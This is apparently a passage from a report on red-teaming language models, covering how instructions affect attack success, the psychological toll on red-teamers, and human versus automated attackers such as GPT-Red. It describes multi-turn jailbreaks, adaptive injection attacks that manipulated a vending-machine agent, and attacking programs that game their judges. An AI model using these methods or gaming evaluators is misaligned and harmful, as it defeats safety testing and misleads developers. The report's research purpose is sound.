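| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without examples / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without definitions of harm / with definitions | 18.7% / 15.1% |

The effect of more detailed instructions depended on the type of harm. For autonomy and physical harm, the success rate fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a narrow instruction helps if it points to a weakness in the target model, but hinders if it points to something the model is well protected against.

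Changing the kind of harm mattered nearly as much as changing the target model. A typical change of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of model by 1.31. From a starting rate of 17%, these would raise success to about 20% and 21%. A report that gives a success rate without the instructions therefore leaves out something almost as important as the chatbot's name. Feffer and colleagues want developers to publish their instructions, or at least describe them along the thirteen lines.

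The results for examples and definitions are less certain than those for the risk. The researchers deliberately varied the risk, but whether the instructions contained examples or definitions depended on which of the five exercises they came from. These sets of instructions, written by a few organisations, also differed in other ways, and simulating thousands of attacks doesn't make up for having only five of them. The same model also judged every attack, and Wan and colleagues found that a different judge or cut-off can substantially change such rates.

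More importantly for manual red-teaming, all the attackers were language models, so the results carry over to people only by inference. Feffer and colleagues got the same main results with a stronger model as the attacker, but they tested no people and say that simulations can't replace research with people. For example, a definition of harm might reduce success by making the attacking model more cautious, which wouldn't apply to someone paid to cause trouble. A person might also get bored partway through long instructions, while a model wouldn't.

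The limited evidence about people is partly consistent with this. Facebook's crowdworkers reported doing better after the researchers rewrote their instructions in 2020. Most of the Korean participants kept the sample attacks they were given open throughout. The researchers had chosen samples on unrelated subjects to avoid steering the participants, who said that examples about regional universities would have helped more. Such examples might have raised their success rate, but would probably also have led them to write more attacks like the examples.

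The electricity company could reasonably start with a short brief that asks all six red-teamers to use the chatbot however they like and write down anything that worries them. In the second round, it can give each person a particular harm to look for and a couple of examples from the first. Precise definitions are most useful to the people who judge the results. In the DeepMind study, raters disagreed about whether a fictional story containing a stereotype broke the rule, and a sentence in their instructions could have settled it.

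## 2022 to 2026: What the work does to the people who do it

Suppose the debt adviser on the electricity company's team spends a morning testing how well the chatbot protects customers' accounts. She plays a man who wants to know where his former partner has moved, so she has to work out what he would already know, what excuse he would give, and how he would keep sounding reasonable. If the chatbot gives her the address, she has done her job well. She hasn't read anything horrible, but she may go home uneasy about how good she was at playing him.

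The more familiar burden of red-teaming is reading hateful, violent or sexual text, which content moderators also do. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) explains that the American manual of mental disorders lists repeated exposure at work to the details of traumatic events, even on a screen, as a possible cause of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

The debt adviser faced the other burden, having to imagine a wrongdoer and act the part. Gillespie and colleagues write that a red-teamer may play a harasser, a sex trafficker or a terrorist, invent a plan for that person, and then judge how harmful the chatbot's answer is. Some first have to study how such people talk. One red-teamer suggested "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work" as a motto for the job.

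Pendse and colleagues use the term "interactional labour" for the red-teamer's whole cycle of attacking and recording. Unlike a moderator, who mostly looks at what other people have made, a red-teamer helps to make the material.

Pendse and colleagues are especially concerned about moral injury, a term from research on war veterans. It means the guilt and shame people can feel after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. PTSD often involves fear of what might happen next, whereas someone with a moral injury may feel safe but think less of themselves.

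### The argument from other jobs

Pendse and colleagues base their argument on comparisons between red-teaming and work that researchers understand better, rather than on new data about red-teamers. They start with evidence that doing harm can hurt people more than seeing it. In several studies, American veterans who had killed someone had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after the researchers controlled for exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have higher rates of depression and anxiety.

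Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming can cause stress even though a red-teamer kills nobody and knows that the chatbot is a program. They cite a virtual-reality experiment by Slater and colleagues, who repeated Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience with a computer-generated victim. Participants gave a virtual woman increasingly strong electric shocks whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. Even participants who communicated with her only through text showed more stress than at baseline, though less than those who could see and hear her.

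This is the most useful comparison, because red-teamers also type messages to something that isn't a person. It suggests that knowing the victim is fake doesn't fully protect people from stress. But stress during an experiment is different from lasting harm, and many people who are tense during a horror film sleep well afterwards. Slater's participants also hurt the virtual woman directly, while the debt adviser only asked for the address of a woman she had invented.

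Actors' daily work is more like red-teamers'. Some actors who played patients with depression or cancer, so that medical students could practise on them, began to have similar symptoms. Others had their characters' nightmares or mistook a character's thoughts for their own. These are reports of individual cases, so they don't show how common the problem is. An actor may also play one character for months, while a red-teamer might play five in an afternoon. Switching so often could make each character easier to leave behind, or it could keep the red-teamer from ever fully getting out of character.

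The other two comparisons are more helpful as sources of advice than as evidence of harm. Therapists can suffer from compassion fatigue, a loss of sympathy from seeing one distressed person after another. Red-teamers may feel something similar because there is always another harm to imagine. Conflict photographers have to look closely at terrible things to document them, and some treat distressing images like radiation, keeping track of their dose. But they are also in danger themselves, and the people in their pictures are real.

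All this makes it plausible that some red-teamers feel guilt and have difficulty leaving a role behind, which is reason enough to look for these problems. But it isn't enough for a company to estimate whether they will affect one red-teamer in fifty or one in three.

### What researchers have measured

The most reassuring results come from Anthropic's 2022 exercise. Ganguli and colleagues write that their red-teamers enjoyed the task and didn't experience significant negative emotions. In a questionnaire about ten feelings, each rated from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very), the average was 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for each of "ashamed", "nervous" and "afraid". "Attentive" scored highest, at 1.73.

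However, the questionnaire was for people who reviewed finished transcripts, and its questions were only about reviewing. Pendse and colleagues cite it as evidence about red-teamers, but it didn't measure how people feel when writing the attacks. Anthropic thought reviewing was the riskier job and gave it only to freelancers with whom its researchers had a closer relationship. The argument about interactional labour implies that attacking should be worse, and Anthropic's figures can't show which job is.

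The sample was also very small, with 49 optional replies from 15 reviewers. An average of 0.31 over 49 replies gives a total of about 15 points, which could mean that reviewers were slightly upset in 15 replies, or very upset in three and nearly as upset in one. If the work seriously affected one person in ten, a random group of 15 would include nobody affected about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). Reviewers who found the transcripts upsetting may also have stopped reviewing or ignored the questionnaire.

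Interviews and personal accounts are much darker. In January 2024 Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong wrote in the Boston Globe that their own red-teaming had taken a deep emotional toll, and that they would remember one image, of a dead face hanging by its hair, for far too long. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, studied people who moderate content, label data or red-team AI systems. Drawing on that study and on press accounts, Pendse and colleagues report that red-teamers have had persistent guilt, poor sleep, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and a constant sense of being on guard, and that they felt worse about themselves the better they were at the work.

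These accounts are good evidence that some red-teamers suffer, but they can't show how many. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22, but only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming. They found participants through contacts and referrals, so the sample wasn't random. There is also less independent evidence than the number of papers suggests. The papers by Gillespie and colleagues and by Pendse and colleagues both rely on Zhang's study, and Jina Suh of Microsoft Research is an author of all three.

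Surveys of content moderators are larger. Gauthier and colleagues questioned 166 moderators employed by contractors and recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They also studied 45 people in the United States, some of them moderators and the rest data labellers or technical-support staff who didn't expect to see much graphic material. In each sample, about 26% of the moderators scored above the usual cut-off for probable PTSD, and between 42% and 49% scored above the cut-off for depression. They cite an estimate that only about 4% of people exposed to potentially traumatic events develop PTSD.

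The American comparison is particularly helpful because trained interviewers assessed the participants. They rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe than the other group's, with an effect size of 1.5. But the American percentages appear to come from only 19 moderators, so 26% would be five people.

Other surveys give different figures. Gauthier and colleagues cite one by Spence and colleagues in which 53% of 167 moderators had a clinical level of distress. Pendse and colleagues cite another by Spence's group, which found moderate to severe distress in 93.1% of 188 moderators. The percentages may differ because the surveys used different samples or cut-offs, and general distress isn't a diagnosis. Neither percentage can be used to reliably predict how many red-teamers will become ill.

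Even the best figures on content moderators could be too high or too low for red-teamers. Moderators may go through hundreds or thousands of items a day, including videos of real violence, while many red-teamers read only text, and some do it for just an hour or two. But red-teamers, unlike moderators, have to think up the material themselves.

These findings can all be true. A freelancer who reads transcripts for a few hours, skips the worst ones and chats with friendly researchers may well enjoy the work, while an employee who spends months pretending to be a child abuser may have nightmares. The same group can also have both reactions. The Korean graduates in the study by Kim and colleagues became more distressed on average within 45 minutes, yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time.

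A better study would measure red-teamers' mood, sleep and guilt before they started and at intervals for perhaps a year, and would keep tracking those who quit. It would also need a group who read the same transcripts without writing any attacks, and a third group doing similar office work with nothing upsetting in it. Researchers could then compare the readers with the office workers to see what harm the reading does, and the red-teamers with the readers to see whether playing the wrongdoer makes it worse, as Pendse and colleagues believe.

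### Employees, contractors, crowdworkers and volunteers

Writing the same attack can be a very different experience depending on who employs the writer. Employees have job security and often get health insurance and counselling, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that they may not be able to refuse a request to red-team. Contractors often get less. Pendse and colleagues mention a contract content moderator who had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist. Crowdworkers usually work alone and may never learn who wanted the attacks. Volunteers get whatever support the organisers choose to provide.

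Companies have good reason to keep working attacks secret, but secrecy agreements can also stop people from complaining about their working conditions, or make them afraid to. Pendse and colleagues suggest that the agreements may cover the attacks but not how it felt to write them, so red-teamers from different companies could meet to discuss those feelings. Red-teamers would be wise to check with a lawyer first. Pendse and colleagues also propose a professional body modelled on the American actors' union, which could bargain for paid time to recover after a session and help contractors get health insurance.

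Secrecy also makes reform less likely. The Triangle Shirtwaist fire of 1911, in which many young garment workers died in full view of the public, helped bring about American workplace safety laws. The legal writer Anna Drootin argues that nothing comparable is likely to happen with content moderators, and Pendse and colleagues expect the same for red-teamers. Guilt and insomnia are harder for the public to see because people tend to suffer from them at home.

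Outsourcing has already caused one scandal in related work. In January 2023, TIME magazine reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label violent and sexual text for a safety classifier. The workers, in Kenya, took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, which Sama said had to cover all its costs. Four workers told TIME that the job had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions after reading one passage. Sama had ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. In July 2023, a group of Kenyan workers petitioned their parliament to investigate.

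These people were labelling text, so their case shows that reading alone can be enough to hurt people. It doesn't show the effects of interactional labour, such as attacking a chatbot. The case also shows how little of the money may reach the workers when a company buys labelling through a contractor in a poorer country. The same could happen with red-teaming, which companies increasingly outsource too.

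Inside companies, the unpleasant work can fall to people with little power. *Organization Matters* describes a Chinese red team consisting of four part-time interns, and a government project in which six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. One red-teamer said the company might offer some guidance in meetings, but staff had to look after their own mental health.

The paper also reports that women gradually took over the testing of AI-generated pornography. The evidence comes mainly from one woman at an e-commerce company. Men on her team had complained that the work affected their health and sex lives, and some moved to other tasks or left. Managers then gave the job to women because they thought women were more stable and less likely to quit. Only two interviewees were women, so the study can't establish how common this is. But it fits earlier research, cited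 in the paper, in which companies treated AI ethics work as a low-status chore and often assigned it to women. Managers can easily fall into this pattern, because excusing everyone who objects leaves the work to the people who feel least able to object.

### Telling people what they are about to see

Crowdworkers often know nothing about a task except its description. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design tasks with sensitive content for crowdworkers. Nine had designed tasks in which workers write attacks. These designers had no shared standard for warnings. One thought an accurate task description was warning enough. Another put words such as "toxicity" in the keywords, and a third mentioned sensitive material without saying what it was. Others named hate speech outright or warned workers that they might feel afraid or depressed.

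The designers mostly guessed at how much workers could take. One assumed that people who spend all day online have already seen everything. Another was astonished when a worker wrote that a task had given him PTSD. A third believed that workers exaggerated their complaints and had stopped asking for feedback, so could not check whether the complaints were true.

Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Worker Discretion Advised*, then asked 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three staff members from crowdsourcing platforms to help design better warnings. They met everybody separately so that workers could speak freely. The three groups wanted different things at almost every stage:

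| Question | Workers | Task designers | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much should a warning reveal? | Enough to decide whether to take part | Not so much that people stay away | Enough to keep both sides using the platform |
| What if someone wants to stop? | They should be free to stop | They should finish if possible | Large numbers shouldn't abandon tasks |
| What should distressing work pay? | More than other work | More if the answers are better | Enough to keep workers while controlling costs |
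| What if a warning was inadequate? | The designer should respond | The designer should make up for the mistake | People should still trust the platform |

The designers' worry about losing participants is reasonable, but it is a weak argument for vague warnings, because a warning is meant to let people decline. A stronger argument is that the people who stay may be unusually hard to upset and might miss answers that would upset others, which is a serious weakness in a red-teamer. A company can address this by recruiting more people and supporting them properly, without hiding what the job involves.

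Even a willing designer may struggle to write a good warning. Some of the designers understood "sensitive" content to mean private information, and others took it to mean anything that might upset someone who had been through something similar. One platform executive suggested giving numbers, such as a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a particular kind of harm. Such a number would help only if workers knew what it referred to. A worker who reads 200 messages, each with a 1 in 100 chance of being harmful, has an 87% chance of seeing at least one harmful message (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

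There is little evidence that warnings reduce distress. Research on social media suggests that people generally like them, but that some warnings make people more anxious beforehand, especially people who have experienced trauma. Their clearest benefit is letting people say no. They may also improve the work, since one designer in the earlier interviews got shorter and vaguer answers after failing to warn workers adequately.

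### What else might protect people

Before its 2022 exercise, Anthropic consulted professionals who had worked on the safety of content moderators. It gave attackers clear warnings, let them choose their own topics, and told them to stay within their personal tolerance for risk. These measures are inexpensive and humane, but they can leave the most disturbing subjects untested. DeepMind accepted a similar tradeoff with its chatbot Sparrow when it limited how much upsetting material red-teamers had to handle.

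Choosing topics also works only if people know their limits. One crowdworker in the design sessions discovered a limit while doing a task that showed a violent fight, and never wanted to see anyone injured again. Others had become used to harmful material and might not notice its effect on them. Some workers said plenty of people would take any task that paid, so a company can't assume that everyone who accepts a task is comfortable with it.

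Anthropic's transcript reviewers could also see a preview and skip anything they didn't want to read. Attackers can't do this, because the chatbot hasn't written its reply yet. If a safety classifier flags a reply, a company could hide it until the red-teamer is ready, but somebody still has to read it to judge the attack. Researchers have explored other ways to reduce the effect of disturbing material, such as blurring it, showing it in greyscale, or having people play Tetris straight afterwards. Most of this research has concerned images and video, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and blurring text would make it unreadable.

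Pay affects whether people can use the other protections. Anthropic's advisers recommended paying for time, because quotas add stress, and its reviewers earned at least $20 an hour. But Anthropic paid attackers on Mechanical Turk for each set of five conversations. It also encouraged people to go for a walk or make a cup of tea between sessions, which is good advice, but only someone on an hourly rate could do so without losing pay.

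Workers can lose more pay by stopping than by taking a break. One designer in *Locating Risk* assured workers that they could leave at any time without harm, but those who left would lose their pay. Someone who quit two-thirds of the way through a $12 task would get nothing for $8 worth of work. Several workers in the later design sessions wanted partial pay, and one designer thought this reasonable because unfinished work could still be useful. Kim and colleagues promised full pay to anyone who stopped, and only one of their 20 participants did, ten minutes before the end. This suggests that promising full pay need not be prohibitively expensive, though a small study of volunteers can't show what would happen on a crowdsourcing platform.

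Higher pay is harder to get right. Several crowdworkers suggested rates of $30 to $50 an hour for distressing tasks, while one reported earning $12.50. Some designers worried that extra money would tempt people who ought to refuse. One proposed paying more without advertising it, which would reduce the temptation but also keep workers from knowing what the job was worth. A platform executive had the better idea of letting people choose between one harmful question and several harmless ones for the same pay. Workers would still be compensated for the harder work, but nobody would have to do it to earn a given amount. The platform would need enough harmless work to offer that choice.

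Gauthier and colleagues recommend limiting how much distressing material people see each day. Spence's surveys support this, since moderators who saw more of it tended to be more distressed. But Gauthier's results suggest that hours of exposure are only part of the problem. Negative thoughts, continuing stress and a habit of avoiding problems consistently predicted worse PTSD and depression, including three months later. Moderators who thought less of their workplace culture were also more depressed. Some of this is circular, because negative thoughts are close to being a symptom of depression, and depressed people may judge their employer more harshly. A daily limit is still sensible, but it probably won't make up for bad management.

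Some of the best evidence is for contact with colleagues, though it comes from content moderators. Pendse and colleagues cite research by Spence's group in which moderators who talked to their colleagues were less distressed. Talking may have helped, or moderators who felt better may have been more sociable. Anthropic gave its reviewers a shared chat channel where they could swap interesting transcripts and ask the researchers questions. A channel like this costs very little and has other benefits, so a company hardly needs to wait for better evidence before setting one up.

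In the same research, moderators with access to mental health services were less distressed, but using the services was not linked to lower distress. People usually see a counsellor when they are already suffering, so this doesn't show that counselling fails. Many moderators also avoid counselling, some because they fear that the counsellor will report back to their employer, and others because they don't want to traumatise the counsellor with what they have seen. Gillespie and colleagues therefore object to the claim that a red-teaming event was safe because nobody used the therapists on call. A counsellor who is independent of the company and already knows what the work involves would remove two of the reasons moderators stay away.

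Pendse and colleagues recommend one protection specifically for interactional labour, borrowed from actors, who use "de-roling" routines to step out of a character and then talk with others about how the part felt. A red-teamer could use a separate computer profile for attacks, think of the malicious user as another person, and spend a few minutes with colleagues at the end of a session. The PersonaTeaming testers' reluctance to misuse characters based on themselves offers a little indirect support. But de-roling rests mostly on actors' professional experience, and Pendse and colleagues cite no trial of it with red-teamers.

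They also suggest telling red-teamers which safety features resulted from their work. Content moderators felt best about their job when they knew they had helped someone, such as a child in danger, but they rarely heard what happened next. Red-teamers should be easier to inform, because the company that receives their attacks usually knows whether it fixed the problem.

The 2026 Korean study gave everyone the same protections, so it couldn't show which of them worked. A company with 40 red-teamers could randomly assign 20 of them to spend 15 minutes de-roling after each session, then compare the two groups' sleep and guilt after a month. A trial this small would detect only a large effect, but several companies could run the same trial and pool their results.

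## 2022 to 2026: Why manual red-teaming does not scale, and what it still adds

Developers want programs to take over some red-teaming partly because the work can distress the people who do it. Human testers are also expensive and slow, and they can try only a tiny fraction of what users will say. Their attacks succeed less often as models improve, and the attacks they collect go out of date.

### Cost and speed

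Anthropic paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for the 38,961 attacks in its 2022 red-teaming exercise, or about $1.50 per attack, according to Ganguli and colleagues. Engineers' time and computing brought the total to at least $600,000, or about $15 per attack. Some of that money went on things Anthropic had to build only once, such as the software the workers used, so a second batch of attacks would probably have been cheaper. But it could hardly have cost less than $1.50 per attack without a pay cut.

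The workers could finish at least ten conversations an hour. At that pace, one person would need about 3,900 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work, to write the whole collection. Hiring more people would get it done sooner but wouldn't lower the total cost.

Skilled red-teamers working on well-protected models take longer. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that experienced red-teamers needed 13 to 17 minutes on average for each successful attack. The red-teamers also spent 240 hours on 43 questions about dangerous biology, or more than five and a half hours per question.

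### Coverage

Even if none of Anthropic's 38,961 attacks had succeeded, the model could still have had rare failures that nobody triggered. If a model fails on a share *p* of messages, the chance that *n* random messages reveal no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. At 95% confidence, a perfect record over 38,961 random messages would still allow for a failure rate of about 1 in 13,000, or some 77,000 failures in a billion messages.

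| Random trials with no failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures in a billion messages | Crowd payments at Anthropic's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38,961 | 1 in 13,000 | 77,000 | $60,000 |
| 500,000 | 1 in 167,000 | 6,000 | $770,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 | $4.6 million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 | $4.6 billion |

However, the rule assumes that testers draw their messages at random from those that users will send, whereas red-teamers deliberately try to make the chatbot fail. They should therefore find failures much more often than ordinary users do, so finding none would be more reassuring than the table suggests, at least on the subjects they tried.

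Failed attacks are evidence only about the subjects the attackers tried. Nobody in Anthropic's exercise asked for harmful code, so even if all 38,961 attacks had failed, they would not have shown whether the model would write it. Repetition also weakens the evidence. About 50 people wrote 80% of the attacks, some of them from a template. If the whole collection was worth only 4,000 independent trials, the true success rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,300 even if every attack had failed.

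A low average failure rate is also little reassurance against deliberate attackers. Once one of them finds a message that works, they can send it again or post it online, as 4chan users did with Tay.

### Falling returns and ageing data

Each failure costs more to find as a model improves. Anthropic's workers reported that 35% of their attacks worked. At $1.54 per attack, a successful attack costs about $4.40 at that rate, and $154 if only 1% work. Facebook's workers had already seen their scores fall over three rounds in 2019.

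Successful attacks can also be rare on Crucible, a public website where people practise attacking AI systems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 30 of its challenges. On the hardest, 0.03% of 55,201 attempts succeeded, and 14 of the 311 people who tried it found a solution. A low success rate is good news about a model, but it leaves developers with very few successful attacks to learn from.

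Attacks written by people soon go out of date. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks from a late 2025 contest on GPT-5.6, OpenAI's latest model by July 2026. All of them failed. The software had scored one as a success, but a person checked it and found that the score was wrong.

Testing only with those old attacks could mislead a developer into thinking that nobody could break the model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked AI agents doing simulated office and travel tasks. A standard, unchanging attack never worked on an agent using GPT-5 Mini, but a program that adapted its attacks to the agent's responses succeeded in 75% of cases.

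Attacks written by programs also become less effective on newer models. OpenAI's announcement of its automated attacker, *GPT-Red* (2026), describes one type of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6. But a program can write new attacks without anyone recruiting another crowd.

### A language model writes the questions

The first large automated alternative appeared in February 2022, while Anthropic's crowdworkers were still at work. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) opens with Peter Lee's admission that Microsoft had made a "critical oversight" with Tay. Perez, Huang and colleagues hoped automation would help developers catch more such oversights before release.

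In their system, built mostly at DeepMind, one language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier judged whether each answer was offensive. The question writer and the chatbot both used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The classifier was a smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned on Facebook's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. The system therefore still relied on Facebook's crowdworkers, because the classifier had learned what counted as a failure from their 2020 labels.

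The researchers tried four ways of producing questions. The simplest was to give Gopher the beginning of a numbered list of questions and let it continue. The second method also gave it examples from the first batch, favouring those that had drawn offensive answers. For the third, they fine-tuned Gopher on the questions that had drawn such answers. The fourth used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to repeat what earns a reward. Gopher's reward was higher when the classifier gave a higher probability that the chatbot's answer was offensive.

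The simplest method produced 500,000 questions. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's answers, or 3.7%. The second and third methods had higher success rates, and the most aggressive version of reinforcement learning exceeded 40%.

Perez and colleagues also gave the same chatbot 2,598 opening questions written by Facebook's crowdworkers. Questions from a gentler version of reinforcement learning, which kept Gopher closer to its usual way of writing, were about as varied as the workers' and about as likely to draw offensive answers. But 36% of the workers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% from the simplest automated method and at most 19% from reinforcement learning. The automated methods were therefore better at finding polite questions that led to offensive answers.

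The large number of failures made some of them easier to trace. The chatbot kept telling a joke about dyslexic people, and the researchers found the joke 546 times in its training text. Developers could remove the joke before training the next model.

In another test, the program asked 100,000 questions about phone numbers. The chatbot gave a number in 3,206 of its answers, and sometimes presented a hospital's number as its own. Automation suits this kind of search particularly well because simple software can recognise a phone number and look for it in the training text, while offensiveness is much harder to recognise.

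### Repetition and mistaken judges

The success rate was over 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the program kept repeating one idea that worked. Anthropic's crowdworkers also reused templates, but a program can repeat an idea hundreds of thousands of times. If a developer fixed that one weakness, most of the collection might become useless.

Casper and colleagues dealt with this problem by also rewarding their attacking program for variety. When they removed that reward in an experiment with GPT-2, the program's prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of them produced toxic text. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes the same difficulty more generally, noting that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or try new ones that don't work.

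OpenAI's later system also had this problem at first. Wallace and colleagues found that its attacker model often settled on a narrow type of attack when trained against a single target model. Training it against several models with different weaknesses encouraged it to look for attacks that suited each one.

Automated red-teaming also depends heavily on the classifier that labels the answers. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers would account for nearly 10,000 of Perez's 18,444 failures. People can discover those mistakes by reading the flagged answers, but they won't see the failures the classifier misses unless they also read answers it passed.

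An attacking program trained to score well with a judge may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the program raised its score by repeating a piece of text many times, although this showed nothing useful about the defence it was testing. They recommend examining what the attacks do instead of trusting a single number. Wallace and colleagues use fixed rules and language models to reject invalid attacks, such as one that already contains the forbidden material and only asks the chatbot to translate it.

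### People against programs

Li and colleagues ran one of the first careful comparisons at Scale AI, a company that does commercial red-teaming. They used 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, to attack a small Llama model protected by four different defences. Most of their red-teamers had tested at least three leading models before those models were released. Each had up to 30 minutes per request. If an attempt only partly worked or a reviewer rejected it, a second or third person could start afresh.

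The researchers ran six automated methods on three of the defences and counted a success if any of the six worked. People still did better, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. People succeeded with 70.4% of the requests on the fourth defence, whose developers had reported that every automated attack they tried had failed. That defence had looked stronger than one of the others in automated tests but was weaker against people.

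The red-teamers could hold a conversation, and about 92% of their successes took more than one message, whereas the programs had to succeed with a single message. But two of the programs could use the model's internal workings, which the people couldn't see. Li and colleagues urge caution about comparing the rates directly. Their results show that the automated tests of the time missed a great deal, but part of the gap may have come from limiting the programs to single messages.

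On Crucible, users who worked entirely by hand eventually solved 47.6% of the challenges they tried, compared with 69.5% for those who used a program for at least part of the work. Mulla and colleagues calculated these rates from 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 challenges over 400 days ending in March 2025. Many of the challenges involved extracting a hidden piece of text.

But the comparison was between people who used programs and people who didn't, and users who could write an attacking program were probably more skilled to begin with. The researchers also had to guess who had used one, partly from how many messages people sent and how quickly, so they may have counted some very persistent people as using programs. On the other hand, users had little reason to write a program for an easy challenge, so the gap could understate the advantage of automation. The overall advantage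 is plausible, but the 22-point gap doesn't measure the effect of automation alone.

When people succeeded manually, their median time was 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for users with programs. That gap may partly reflect which challenges were automated, since anyone who solves one quickly by hand has no need for a program. Automated sessions averaged about 473 attempts, compared with eight for manual sessions, so a program could keep running long after a person would have got bored.

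Nasr and colleagues compared a paid public contest with an automated search on the same 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 tries at each. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them scored 75%, or about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

The contestants achieved their perfect score collectively. Up to several hundred people might attempt a scenario, while the program had one run at each, and Nasr and colleagues expect that more runs would have helped it considerably. The contest also rewarded short attacks, so people may have spent time shortening attacks that already worked. A company that can attract hundreds of contestants might reasonably prefer them to the program, but for one choosing between the program and a single average red-teamer, the program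 was probably the better choice even in 2025.

The latest comparison, which OpenAI published in July 2026, is much more one-sided. GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models while those models learned to resist. It can try an attack, study the target's response and revise the attack before submitting it. OpenAI recreated the agent contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran in late 2025 and tested GPT-Red in it against GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

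GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had only one attempt and couldn't test it first. It did considerably better when it could experiment on the target.

OpenAI's announcement gives the results, including the 13%, as shares of scenarios, but the paper describes them as average success rates. An average over contestants' attacks includes beginners and failed experiments, so it's a poor guide to what the best contestant, or all the contestants together, could find. The people in Nasr's contest would also have averaged far below 100%. GPT-Red has clearly overtaken the typical contestant, but the figures don't show that it found everything the crowd did.

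GPT-Red also attacked a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the machine's agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. People had chosen all three goals, and GPT-Red had practised on a simulation first.

To reach this performance, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with about as much computing as OpenAI used for the later stages of training its recent GPT-5 models. They call it the largest documented training run for safety. OpenAI keeps the model to itself so that criminals can't use it. Most other organisations can't afford to build anything similar, so they still have to choose between people and weaker programs.

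GPT-Red now beats the typical contestant by a wide margin when somebody has written the scenario, set the goal and defined success. None of these four comparisons tested whether a program would identify a kind of harm that nobody had listed. Wallace and colleagues add that their result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may find scenarios or types of attack that it hasn't explored.

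OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which resists all but 0.05% of the attacks that GPT-Red sends it directly as a user. That is a large improvement, but a model trained against one attacker is likely to do well against that same attacker. OpenAI still uses human red-teamers, both its own and from outside the company.

### Can a program judge the answers?

Automated attacks elicit far too many answers for people to read, so programs usually judge the answers too. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 13 used any human annotation, often alongside software.

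They compared eight automated judges with a human annotator, who had counted 48 of the 1,040 replies as successful attacks. The judges' agreement with the annotator ranged from 0.21 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best judge was GPT-4o with written criteria and instructions to answer yes or no. The table shows the errors of four of the others, taking the human's labels as correct.

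| Automated judge | Successes missed, out of 48 | Other replies wrongly counted |
|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

OpenAI Moderation, a tool for detecting harmful content, flagged 58 replies (5.6%) and the person flagged 48 (4.6%), but they flagged only 13 of the same replies. The tool's precision was therefore 13/58, or 0.22, and its recall was 13/48, or 0.27, for an F1 of about 0.25. The two success rates were close because the tool's 45 false positives nearly offset its 35 misses, so comparing only those rates would have made the tool look fairly accurate.

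Some of these errors occurred because the tool assessed the reply without the request, and it often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. It also had no category for misinformation, which accounted for 23 of its 35 misses. The tool may work well for its intended purpose, but it was unsuitable for this one.

The GPT-4o judge's success suggests that clear criteria help, although only one person labelled the replies. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers define harm, choose a judge that fits, and check it against a small sample labelled by people with relevant expertise.

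The expertise needed to judge an answer can be hard to find. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker model that can pursue new goals written in ordinary language. Software judged whether its attacks succeeded, although the paper acknowledges that human evaluation would have been better. For some of the new goals, only a specialist could tell whether an answer was actually harmful. Automating the questions therefore does not solve the problem Anthropic had with chemistry in 2022.

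### What automation leaves to people

Feffer and colleagues argue that automated red-teaming still involves people. Someone has to write the instructions, and in their simulations the instructions affected what the attackers found. They describe the range of risks an exercise covers as a design decision, because a program told to look for violence may run a million attacks without ever testing for bad financial advice, the failure that matters most to a bank's customers.

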